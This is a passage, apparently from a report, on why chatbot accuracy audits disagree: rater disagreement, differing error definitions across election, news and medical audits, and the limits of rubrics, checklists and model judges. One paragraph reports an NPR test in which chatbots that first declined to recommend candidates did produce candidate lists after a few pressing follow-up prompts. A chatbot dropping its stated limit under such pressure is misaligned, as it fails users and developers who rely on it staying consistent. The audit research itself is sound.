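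Zhang and colleagues read pairs of replies that had split raters in HelpSteer2 and a similar dataset, MultiPref, to find out why. Length was the most common cause, contributing to disagreement in 44% of the HelpSteer2 examples and 38% of those from MultiPref. Unclear prompts contributed in about a fifth. For example, one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One reply described such a server and the other imitated its command line, and raters could reasonably prefer either.

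Errors in the replies contributed to only 24% of the disagreements in HelpSteer2 and 14% in MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the replies without asking the raters, and the researchers' agreement about the causes had a kappa of just under 0.6. The raters were also judging overall quality. If they had judged only factual accuracy, length would have been a poor reason to disagree, and missed errors would probably have contributed to a larger share of the disagreements.

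The table's data on psychiatrists come from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). After a 90-minute training session, three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. Their agreement was measured with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies. It was 0.20 for correctness, 0.26 for relevance and 0.09 for whether a reply made clear the limits of an AI.

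Interviews explained the lowest figure. One psychiatrist gave high marks for stating limits only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional, and so gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5. Of the replies that another psychiatrist gave a 4, this one gave 96% a 2.

Jafari and colleagues treat this as a clash of values that better measurement can't resolve. They have good evidence that the psychiatrists applied different standards, since scoring mistakes would not produce such a regular gap. But if the rubric had included a rule on whether a reply needs an explicit reminder, the scores would probably have been much closer. The psychiatrists might still disagree about whether the rule was right, and whoever commissioned the audit would have to decide.

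### Experts and crowd workers

Using experts should at least reduce disagreement caused by missing knowledge. Crowd workers' scores often differ from experts' scores. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), the median weighted kappa between crowd workers and experts was 0.33, and the crowd gave higher average scores on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared the crowd's median scores for summaries with experts' scores and found an alpha of −0.35 for consistency, which is worse than chance. A model judge, Gemma 3, reached 0.65.

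The same pattern appears outside chatbot audits. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels from crowd workers and language models with the original coders' labels for texts from 14 published studies. Agreement with the original coders was low for both groups, with an average alpha of 0.20 for crowd workers and 0.33 for language models.

Crowd workers disagree with one another. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 of them judged 900 chatbot replies. Agreement (alpha) between each worker and the mean of the others was 0.32, compared with 0.58 between OpenAI's o3 model and the workers' mean. This doesn't prove that o3 judged the replies better than the workers did, because their mean score is a good standard only if they don't share the same mistakes.

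Expert raters can disagree too. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), eight to ten experts rated each simulated counselling session, and the reliability of a single expert's score ranged from 0.03 to 0.26. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts agreed well on how much replies soothed the user (kappa 0.80) but less on endorsement (0.40).

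Specific questions may help more than expertise alone. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians used a detailed rubric to judge how chatbots handle suicide risk. Chance-corrected agreement between their consensus and a model judge using the same rubric was about 0.8. The three psychiatrists answered broader questions, such as how severe the potential harm was, and suicide was among the topics that divided them most. The two studies used different replies, and the 0.8 figure measures agreement with a model rather than among clinicians, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

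### One correct label or the whole spread

Most audits reduce the raters' judgements to one label, by majority vote or by taking the mean. This is the right aim for many factual questions. If two of five raters wrongly believe that a festival takes place in mid-May, there is no benefit in preserving their mistake as a point of view. Auditors also need definite labels to count errors, and developers have to decide whether to fix a reply.

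Combining scores also makes slips less important. If r is the reliability of one rater's score, the reliability of the mean of k raters is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The pooled single-rater reliability for the three psychiatrists was 0.269. For the mean of three raters, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.525, which matches the published value. With eleven such raters, the reliability of the mean would be about 0.80. By this argument, low agreement is a reason to hire more raters, and no single rater's opinion matters much.

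But a reliable mean can still be hard to interpret. On stating an AI's limits, the most lenient psychiatrist averaged 3.8 and the strictest 2.1. The midpoint, about 3, reflects neither one's view. Hiring more psychiatrists would make the mean more stable, but its value would still depend on the mix of strict and lenient raters hired. Three raters can also average 3 by all giving a 3 or by giving 1, 3 and 5. The developer may need to improve a reply that all three scored 3, but should find out why the raters disagreed before changing one scored 1, 3 and 5.

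Keeping every score also has a drawback. Raters may differ because they made careless mistakes, didn't know the facts or applied different considered standards, and a reader who sees scores of 1, 3 and 5 can't tell which. An audit team should therefore correct mistakes, clarify the rules and check disputed facts before publishing the scores. The remaining differences are more likely to be ones that readers need to know about.

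Removing those differences can affect chatbot training, because developers often use human ratings to train a reward model, a program that predicts which reply people will prefer and guides the chatbot's training. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored one reply above the other by almost as much when raters had split as when they had agreed. This happened even when the models were trained on every rater's choice, though predicting a range of scores helped to identify the disputed cases.

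They also found that model judges tend to pick a winner when people are divided, and that this can penalise a chatbot for asking what an unclear request means. When the traveller asks what to take for a ten-hour flight, some raters will prefer a packing list and others a clarifying question. If the majority prefers the list, a single label will record the clarifying question only as the worse reply.

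## Why published audits report different error rates

Even if raters agree about every reply, an audit's organisers must decide which labels count as errors. Suppose 100 travellers each ask a chatbot about seeing cherry blossom in Japan, and the raters agree on how to label the replies.

| Kind of reply | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60 | Gives the right week for Kyoto |
| Declined | 8 | Says that it can't give festival dates |
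| Outdated or incomplete | 14 | Gives last year's entry price |
| Minor falsehood | 12 | Gets a temple's founding year wrong |
| Seriously misleading | 6 | Recommends a festival that will have ended |

Defensible rules give error rates from 6% to 40%.

| What counts as an error | Share of all 100 replies | Share of the 92 that answered |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously misleading replies | 6% | 7% |
| Replies with any falsehood, minor or serious | 18% | 20% |
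| Answers with any fault | 32% | 35% |
| Anything other than a sound answer | 40% | |

Each rule suits a different reader. A tourist office that wants to know how many visitors will make a wasted journey needs the 6%. A guidebook publisher would have to correct all 18 replies with falsehoods, and the chatbot's developer may care most about the 40 users who didn't get a sound answer. The 18% is also debatable. A strict fact-checker would add the outdated replies, because last year's price is false today, but not the incomplete ones.

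The choice of rule can also change which chatbot looks better. Suppose a more cautious chatbot answers 55 of the same 100 questions soundly, declines 25, and gives 10 outdated or incomplete replies, 6 with minor falsehoods and 4 that are seriously misleading. It does better than the first chatbot under the first three rules, which count 4%, 10% and 20% of all its replies as errors. It does worse under the last rule, with 45% against the first chatbot's 40%.

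### Four audits compared

Published audits also differ in their questions, dates, chatbots and auditors. Two audits tested chatbots on voters' questions before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, summarised a study that the nonprofit commissioned from the firm Dewey Digital. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) reviewed 2,400 responses for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation.

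For news, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) presents a study by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. For health, *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduces a test of how much harm a chatbot's medical recommendations could do, and *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) summarises NOHARM's results.

| | Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | De la Fuente and colleagues | EBU | *First, do NOHARM* |
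|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Google's suggested searches about voting and 63 close races | 15 voter questions and 5 leading questions for each of 10 states, in English and Spanish | News and current affairs, in 14 languages | Cases that primary care doctors refer to specialists for advice |
| Dates | October 2026 | June 2026 | Mid-2025 | Published in 2025 |
| Chatbots | Five chatbots and two Google search features | Six models | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | 20 language models and 4 clinical tools |
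| Auditors | Dewey Digital | Seven analysts, after a model's first check | Journalists from the broadcasters | Physicians |
| Error | A stated fact is wrong or outdated | The answer is incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | A significant problem, for instance with accuracy, sourcing or context | The advice could cause severe harm |
| Refusals | Separate count in a comparison of languages | Separate label | A fault, but under 1% of replies | "Do nothing" serves as a comparison |
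| Result | 13.9% of answers about how to vote | 29% of English answers to voter questions | 45% | Up to 24.6% of cases |

Nothing in the bottom row shows that chatbots handle elections better than news or medicine. Even the two election studies are hard to compare.

### Election answers

Much of the gap between 13.9% and 29% comes from incomplete answers. The nonprofit counted facts that a chatbot stated wrongly. The institute's analysts compared each reply with a prepared answer that contained everything a voter would need. They labelled 16% of the English replies incomplete or unclear and 12% outdated or inaccurate (the total of 29% reflects rounding). The 12% is close to the nonprofit's 13.9%, but partly by chance, because the questions, states, months and chatbots all differed.

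Both studies also estimated how many answers could cause someone to lose their vote. The nonprofit estimated 5.9%, counting answers that might lead a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. De la Fuente and colleagues estimated 12%, counting every outdated or inaccurate reply as potentially harmful. But their coding rules define an incomplete reply as one that is right at its core but could still lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. Including incomplete replies would raise their estimate to 29%.

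Audits can report similar rates for the same chatbot even when they count different things. The nonprofit found that Claude was wrong or outdated on one in three voting questions and ChatGPT on one in ten. In the institute's audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell short in 36% of English replies and GPT-5.5 in 11%. The institute's figures include incomplete replies and the nonprofit's don't, so the audits agree more clearly on the ranking, with ChatGPT ahead of Claude in both, than on the rates. But rankings also depend on the questions and the date. The British consumer group Which? gave ChatGPT its second-lowest score in a test that covered subjects such as savings allowances and broadband.

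Refusals hardly affect the institute's English rate, since the other labels account for nearly every reply. They matter more in the nonprofit's study. On the same voting questions, 14% of English replies and 32% of Spanish ones were "a refusal, an error or no answer", where "error" presumably means a technical failure. Suppose 15% of the answers the chatbots did give in each language were wrong. If the total also included the replies without an answer, the error rate would be about 13% in English and 10% in Spanish, and the chatbots would appear more accurate in Spanish even though they answered fewer questions.

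How an auditor words a question affects how much a chatbot leaves out. Utah's mail ballots have a field for four digits of identification, but officials can count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the institute asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 replies mentioned the signature check. Of 36 replies to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits and four explained the signature check. An audit that asked only narrow questions would therefore find fewer omissions than voters would encounter when asking how to vote by mail.

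A few hard questions can also raise the rate. The institute chose its ten states partly because their rules had changed or were in dispute, and it warns against treating the results as typical of the country. Four of its 150 voter questions account for roughly a tenth of all the outdated or inaccurate replies. One was about Arizona, where voters have five calendar days to fix a signature problem. Five of the six models gave the old deadline of five business days. Replacing that question with an easier one would improve Arizona's score even if the chatbots stayed the same.

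### The companies' objections

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises a story by NPR, the US public radio network, about the nonprofit's study and a smaller test by NPR. Anthropic objected that the researchers had sent some questions through its API, the connection for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. Publishing that internal comparison would let readers judge the objection.

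OpenAI said that the experiment "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" and doesn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That objection applies to NPR's test, in which reporters pressed chatbots to suggest candidates, but not to the nonprofit's questions about voting rules, which came word for word from Google's search suggestions. In the reported objections, neither company identified an answer that the auditors had wrongly marked as false.

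Developers have objected before to audits that test models through APIs instead of public products. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) describes a test of five models by experts. According to VOA, the experts judged 51% of the answers inaccurate, 40% harmful, 38% incomplete and 13% biased (an answer could have more than one fault). Meta replied that its public product would have given more accurate answers than the API did. De la Fuente and colleagues also used APIs for five of their six models, and acknowledge that voters may see different answers in the apps.

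A fair audit can also go out of date within months. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that ChatGPT now included voting information from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles it with state and local officials. The institute had collected its answers in June, so its 11% for GPT-5.5 describes an earlier version of the product than the one voters had by election day.

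### Several rates from one set of answers

Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", but only about 36% contained a factual error, so more than half of all the election answers failed without one. The newsletter anchorchange, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, wrote that chatbots get fact-checking "wrong nearly every time", which is true only if "wrong" includes accurate answers that were biased or used poorly chosen sources.

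The EBU study also gives several error rates. ASIS International reports that 81% of replies had a problem of some kind and 45% had a significant one. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* gives a figure of only 20% for major accuracy errors, well below the share in its headline. Serious sourcing problems were more common, at 31%, and a reply with true claims could count towards the 45% because of a wrong attribution.

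Gemini also raised the average. Radiodays Europe lists the rates of significant problems as 76% for Gemini, 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. The mean is 45%, or 34% without Gemini. Most of Gemini's problems concerned sources, so its 76% is a poor measure of how often it got facts wrong.

An earlier BBC study found significant problems in 51% of answers to questions about BBC news. The fair comparison is with the BBC's questions in the later study, where the rate was 37%, a drop of 14 percentage points. Comparing 51% with the later study's headline figure of 45% would show a drop of only 6 points.

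The auditors in both studies were journalists, who know their own coverage well but have a stake in how chatbots treat it. In an article on the first BBC study, The Decoder suggested adding independent reviewers.

A change in the number of refusals can look like a change in accuracy. NewsGuard, a US company that rates news sources, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims about the news. They did so for 35% of prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard attributed the rise partly to chatbots "eschewing caution". Suppose the chatbots had declined 30 of every 100 prompts in 2024 and none in 2025. The rate among prompts they answered would then have risen from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than the published figures suggest, though users would still have seen almost twice as many false claims.

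Desmarais (2025), in *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*, reported NewsGuard's 35% rate as false information in one in three answers. But the test consists of prompts about claims that NewsGuard already knows to be false, so the rate can't apply to chatbot answers in general, or to all false claims. In the institute's audit, chatbots refuted 91% of the false or misleading claims in English and affirmed only 1%. Fact-checkers had already covered those claims extensively, while NewsGuard found chatbots weakest during breaking news.

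Journalists sometimes treat results from different tests as a trend. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Search was completely accurate on 28% of 200 queries. It then says the numbers "have not improved" and cites the Forum AI study. Forum AI used other questions and another definition of failure, so its results can't show whether ChatGPT would now do better on the original 200 queries.

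### Answers that change from day to day

The institute ran each prompt once and notes that a model can give a materially different answer the next time. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its team scored the replies to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Consistency meant giving materially the same answer over time and when asked in a different way.

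Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. Some answers presented old figures as current or applied the rules of one part of the United Kingdom to all of it. The chatbots also clearly failed on consistency a handful of times, including one case where a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

Asking the same questions repeatedly can reveal a difference between chatbots that a single round would hide. For example, two chatbots might each answer the same 20 questions every day for 70 days. One gets every question wrong on a random tenth of the days. The other always gets the same two questions wrong and the rest right. Both have an error rate of 10%. But if an audit counts a question as failed when the chatbot gets it wrong even once, the first chatbot will almost certainly fail all 20 and the second will fail two. If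 the audit counts a question as failed only when the chatbot gets it wrong on most days, the first will almost certainly fail none and the second will still fail two.

The distinction also matters to users, because asking again may expose the first chatbot's errors, while the second will repeat its false answer. More days of testing don't broaden the sample of questions, though. Asking 22 questions a day for 70 days would produce 1,540 replies from each chatbot, all to the same 22 questions.

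Some published evidence gives no error rate. Full Fact has listed individual mistakes, such as Grok saying that a fire in Glasgow was in Tel Aviv. These examples prove that errors happen, but nobody can say how often without a count of the correct answers.

### Omissions in medical advice

Medical audits show how much an auditor can miss by checking only what a reply states. *No-Harm-Jury* reports that NOHARM had 1,100 tasks and 12,747 expert annotations across ten medical specialties. For the worst system, severe harm was possible in 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a claim-by-claim check for false statements would have missed.

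NOHARM also includes a "do nothing" option, so readers can compare the harm of a recommendation with the harm of inaction. The same comparison would help an auditor judge a refusal. Refusing is harmless if the question can wait, but it may be the worst available reply if the user needs help immediately.

Auditors who measure omissions must also decide how serious an omission has to be to count as an error. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions in clinical answers from 0 to 4. On one of its scenarios, five models scored 2 and a sixth scored 3. All six would fail if scores of 2 or higher counted as errors, but only the sixth would fail if the threshold were 3.

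### Three criteria for the same tutoring dialogues

In most of these comparisons, the audits differ in too many ways to show how much the definition of error affected the result. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) varied only the definition. Five small language models tutored a simulated student, played by another model, who held a mistaken belief about mathematics. After five turns of tutoring, the student tried a new problem. The researchers then scored the same 2,250 dialogues by three criteria.

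| Criterion | What counts as success | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict match | The student's answer contains the exact text of the key | 42.1% | 57.9% |
| Numeric match | The student gives the right number, within a tolerance | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| Model judge | The student's answer or reasoning shows understanding, in any wording | 81.3% | 18.7% |

Changing the criterion moved the success rate by 39 percentage points, while changing the tutor moved it by less than 7 under any one criterion. Qwen-2.5-7B scored highest under strict matching and Qwen3.5-9B scored highest under the model judge, but the differences between these two were small enough that they could be due to chance.

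The judge passed 949 dialogues that the strict criterion had failed. In 222 of them, the strict criterion was clearly wrong, because the student had given the right number in a form that the software didn't recognise. The other 727 are harder to assess. The judge accepted paraphrases of the right answer and evidence of sound reasoning, so a student who understood the method but made an arithmetic slip might have passed. Whether that counts as a success depends on whether the tutor was meant to teach the method or get the student to a correct answer.

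On 100 of the clearer dialogues, human raters found success in 88%, close to the 85% to 89% found by four model judges and well above the 52% from strict matching. But the researchers had asked the raters to assess understanding, which the judge also rated, so their agreement supports the judge only as a measure of understanding. The student was also a model, and Lee and colleagues stress that none of the rates shows how much real pupils would learn.

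### Follow-up questions, users' purposes and human alternatives

The institute tested each question without any earlier or later conversation, which can miss how a chatbot responds to follow-up prompts. In a small NPR test described in Bot Mutiny, reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, including one that said the user was "in a hurry", every chatbot except Gemini had given lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters. An audit that stopped after the first reply would have recorded five refusals. Follow-up questions could also improve a chatbot's result, for instance if a voter asks whether a deadline is still current and gets a correction.

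Auditors seldom know why people would ask their questions either. The nonprofit used the exact wording of popular searches, and the institute consulted election officials, so both sets of questions are realistic. But in a poll reported by anchorchange, voters most often named summarising news or topics (44%) and checking claims (43%) as uses for political information. A test of voting rules covers neither use, though a mistake about a deadline may do more harm than a poor summary.

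The number of people affected by errors also depends on how often people ask the question. Anthropic told NPR that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September, which would be 1,000 requests in ten million conversations. An audit can give the error rate for such requests, but the developers hold the data on how often people make them.

An error rate also doesn't show whether people would do better without the chatbot. A voter might otherwise use a search engine, ask a relative or visit the state's election website. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) in effect calls for a comparison with the election website, since the centre regards official sites as the best source and found that chatbots directed voters to them less than half the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026)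 compared chatbots with search engines. The chatbots debunked false stories about three quarters of the time, and one expert said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine.

Some medical studies score people and chatbots on the same scale. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* reports that 17.3% of experts' answers about weight-loss operations were incorrect, compared with 5.4% of chatbots' answers. "Incorrect" included answers that lacked key information, so the experts may have lost points for being brief. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* reports that physicians scored higher than ChatGPT on advice about medicines. The evaluators in that study recognised the chatbot's replies at least 98.6% of the time, perhaps because the replies were typically more than twice as long as the physicians'. The evaluators' opinions of AI could therefore have influenced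 the scores. Editing both sets of answers to a similar length and style would hide the source better, but it might also remove differences that matter to patients.

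## Rubrics and model judges meant to keep the criteria apart

Two audits with the same definition of an error can still produce unreliable scores if raters let one criterion influence another. Telling raters to judge each error separately did not prevent this in the mismatched-reply test, so researchers have tried stronger measures. They split the work between raters, ask narrower questions, disqualify some replies or write a checklist for each prompt. Increasingly, they also use a language model to do the scoring, but it can confuse the criteria too.

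### Rating one criterion at a time

*RankME* (Novikova et al., 2018) tested whether raters distinguish criteria better when each one is a separate task. Crowd workers rated 100 sentences from each of three programs that turned structured data into text. The criteria were informativeness (whether the sentence gave all the useful information in the data), naturalness (whether a native speaker could have produced it) and overall quality.

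In one setup, workers saw the data and rated all three criteria together. In the other, workers rated each criterion in a separate task, and those rating naturalness did not see the data. The table shows the correlations between the scores, which were on a six-point scale.

| Pair of criteria | Rated together | Rated separately |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| Informativeness and quality | 0.00 | 0.54 |

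Rating the criteria in separate tasks removed the link between naturalness and quality but strengthened the one between informativeness and quality. Novikova and colleagues think the second link persisted because workers saw the data when rating both informativeness and quality. If so, what raters can see may matter more than how many questions they answer at once. The experiment can't settle this, because the workers who rated naturalness separately were also no longer shown the data.

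A correlation near zero isn't necessarily a success either. The question about quality mentioned grammar and fluency, so a sentence that no native speaker would write should have lost points on both criteria. Perhaps workers who could see the data judged quality mainly by content.

Separate tasks also made raters agree more about quality. The intraclass correlation rose from 0.02 to 0.41 on the six-point scale, and reached 0.68 with RankME. Workers using RankME see several sentences side by side and score each against a reference, so a sentence twice as good as the reference gets twice its score. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) used RankME to rate 20 systems and a baseline, again with separate tasks for quality and naturalness.

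In a chatbot audit, one rater could judge coherence from the reply alone while another judges intent from the whole conversation. But only someone who sees both the reply and the conversation can spot some flaws, such as the Japan reply's conflict with the fixed dates.

### Yes-or-no labels for specific behaviours

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* introduces ABC-Eval, a method that replaces broad ratings with narrow questions. Each chatbot message gets 16 yes-or-no labels, divided into eight tasks, which cover false facts, irrelevance, ignoring the user, contradictions and repetition.

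Workers trained for each task on three conversations that the researchers had written to illustrate the labels. After each one, the software showed workers their mistakes and the reasons for them. Only those who made very few mistakes on the third could start the real work.

The researchers then compared ABC-Eval with three other methods on the same chatbot conversations: rating each message from 1 to 5, rating the whole conversation from 1 to 5, and choosing the better of two conversations. Workers agreed with each other more on most of ABC-Eval's yes-or-no labels than on most of the ratings or choices.

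The labels were also often better at distinguishing the chatbots. Of the six possible pairs among the four chatbots, five showed a statistically significant difference on the self-contradiction label. Only two pairs did on ratings of consistency, whether workers rated messages or whole conversations, and only one did on side-by-side choices. Most of the labels that helped predict users' ratings also added information that the other labels didn't, while whole-conversation ratings overlapped heavily with one another.

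Labelling one conversation with the final set of labels took a median of about 15 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for rating it as a whole and 20 minutes for rating every message.

A yes-or-no label shows whether a reply contains a kind of error, but not how serious the error is. The labels also cover only the behaviours their designers listed. None of the 16 covers a conclusion that does not follow from its reasons, such as the claim that Kyoto's blossom ends early because the city is small.

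### A gate for replies that miss the request

Separate scores don't stop a chatbot from doing well on one criterion by neglecting another. To prevent this, the faithfulness test in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a check that every reply must pass. Each of the test's 1,719 prompts contains a document, a request and an instruction to answer only from the document. In one of the paper's examples of a bad reply, the user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, and the reply says only that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. This is faithful to the document but useless to the reader.

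The scoring has three steps:

1. Model judges decide whether the reply sufficiently addresses the request. If it doesn't, it counts as inaccurate, however faithful it is.
2. The judges compare the reply with the document. One unsupported claim is enough to fail it.
3. The final score combines the verdicts of three judges from different companies, because models tend to favour their own writing.

A gate that disqualifies evasive replies can reverse a ranking. Suppose one chatbot gives 90 faithful replies out of 100, but 30 of those 90 are evasive. Another gives 75 faithful replies out of 100, of which 5 are evasive. The first chatbot wins 90 to 75 if every faithful reply counts, but the second wins 70 to 60 once the gate removes the evasive ones.

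Grice made truthfulness a condition for the other maxims, whereas this test first checks whether a reply meets the user's request. The order makes no difference, because both verdicts are yes or no and a reply must pass both. It would matter if the second criterion were scored on a scale, because a reply that failed the first would get no points, while one that passed could still get some.

The gate also makes borderline cases more important. The Japan reply does eventually tell the traveller that the blossom will be over, so one judge might pass it and another disqualify it. Its accurate claims would count only if it passed. A combined score also doesn't show whether a chatbot was evasive or made things up, so an audit with a gate should publish both failure rates.

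The test's check for faithfulness was weak at first. Jacovi and colleagues tried several prompts for each judge on about 400 replies with human labels, and kept the best. With those prompts, the three judges accepted between 32% and 56% of the replies that people had labelled unfaithful. Those models date from 2024, and better judges have since replaced them in the test.

### Checklists for each prompt

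A gate is a general test of whether a reply addresses the request, while a checklist states what a good reply to a particular prompt contains. OpenAI's HealthBench uses checklists written by physicians for medical conversations. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design for roughly 1,500 questions about images. For each question, human annotators listed the relevant facts and marked some as essential.

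A model judge then gives one verdict on whether the reply covers the essential facts and another on whether it avoids contradicting the list, the image or common knowledge. A reply counts as accurate only if it passes both.

| Model | Covers the essential facts | No contradiction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.4% | 57.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 59.9% | 64.7% | 44.1% |
| Grok 4 | 57.8% | 32.0% | 25.7% |

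GPT-5 left out essential facts more often than Gemini 3 Pro and contradicted the facts less often, though the two have nearly the same figure in the last column. Grok 4 covered almost as much as GPT-5, but about twice as many of its replies contained a contradiction. These models are a year or more old, but the same method would show such differences between newer ones.

Under the strict rule for contradictions, a reply can fail because of a small error. One reply about a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it gave the wrong colour and position for the artist's signature. Another failed because it named the wrong genus of butterfly, the only thing the user had asked for.

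A list can also miss a reasonable reading of the question. A user asked when a locomotive "was introduced", and the list gave 1949. The reply dated the model line to 1939 and this locomotive's construction to 1945. The judge called both dates contradictions, although a model line can come out ten years before a particular locomotive enters service. Human raters confirmed only 63% of the contradictions the judge reported.

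*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) reports a small trial with one judge in which a checklist was about four times worse than an overall rating from 0 to 5 at separating five systems. Anand then dropped the checklist. Perhaps the systems met most of its items and differed in ways it didn't cover. But some of the differences in the overall ratings could have come from length or style, which a checklist rightly leaves out.

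Auditors could look for gaps in their checklists by asking users what is wrong with replies that passed every item. A traveller, for example, might say that an itinerary was correct but exhausting. If several users raise the same complaint, it probably belongs on the checklist.

### Combining the scores

Any audit that names a best chatbot or reply has to combine its criteria somehow. Suppose three replies get these scores out of 5.

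| Reply | Accuracy | Coherence | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Reply A is accurate and well argued but answers the wrong question. Reply B serves the user but contains some errors, and reply C is good on all three criteria but excellent on none. Each ranks first under some reasonable rule for combining the criteria.

| Rule | Best reply |
|---|---|
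| Highest average | B and C tie at 4 |
| Highest of the lowest scores | C |
| Accuracy first | A |
| Weights of 20% for accuracy and 40% each for coherence and intent | B |
| Intent of at least 3, then accuracy | C |
| Intent of at least 3, then coherence | B |

With a weighted average, A beats C whenever intent has a weight of less than 25%, and B beats C whenever coherence has more weight than accuracy. Equal weights are also a judgment about what matters, since they treat one point of accuracy as worth exactly one point of intent. An encyclopedia publisher would probably want accuracy to count for more, while a helpline would probably give more weight to intent.

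Designers could try to avoid choosing the weights themselves by fitting them to predict users' overall ratings, but the weights would then reflect what users notice. In the ABC-Eval study, a chatbot's use of knowledge was a poor predictor of how highly users rated a conversation, so this method would give factual errors little weight. That may be acceptable for small talk but not for medical advice, and designers can't tell from the ratings which kind of conversation an audit should serve.

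Published rankings depend on this choice too. Cheng and colleagues average four tests into one FACTS score, which put OpenAI's o3 at 52.0, just ahead of Claude 4.5 Opus at 51.3. On the test of faithfulness to a document, Claude scored 62.1 and o3 scored 36.2. A law firm choosing a model to summarize contracts would have chosen badly by relying on the average. The researchers recommend looking at the four scores separately.

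### How widely researchers use model judges

A model can act as the rater in all these designs. It receives the criterion, the reply and a scale, and returns a score within seconds. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) measured how common this has become. They used language models to extract details from 14,171 papers presented at four conferences between 2020 and 2025, and analysed 3,334 on common text-generation tasks.

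Fewer than 1% of those papers used a model judge before 2023, but 46% did in 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Papers with a model judge were still 28% more likely to include human evaluation, after adjusting for year, task and conference, so judges haven't simply replaced people.

Only 16% of the 2025 papers compared a model judge with human raters, which is about a third of the 2025 papers that used a judge. Over the whole period, 254 of the 679 papers that used a judge made this comparison (37%). Those 254 are less than 8% of all 3,334 papers. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites that 8% as the share of studies with a judge that checked it against people, which makes the practice look much rarer than it is.

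Where papers did compare model judges with people, agreement depended on the criterion. In figures that Yang and colleagues collected by hand from 70 papers, judges matched people moderately well on overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower. This may be partly because scores for these two criteria now vary so little. Even so, a judge checked only on overall quality would be a poor source of separate scores for coherence.

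### Whether model judges confuse the criteria

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested model judges by making 18 kinds of change to 1,000 good texts, such as summaries of conversations. Each kind was meant to damage one quality. Human annotators confirmed which scores ought to fall. A judge then scored the original and altered texts on 11 criteria, with 5 as the top score.

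The table shows the average number of points that GPT-3.5 deducted after four of the changes.

| Change | Grammar | Coherence | Agreement with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspell some words | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| Alter a fact so that it conflicts with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 |
| Put the sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Insert a wrong "therefore" or "however" | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

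The coherence scores are the most worrying because they fell by almost 3 points when a fact was wrong, which should not have affected them, but barely changed when a false "therefore" damaged the logic. Someone using them to look for bad reasoning would have found factual errors instead.

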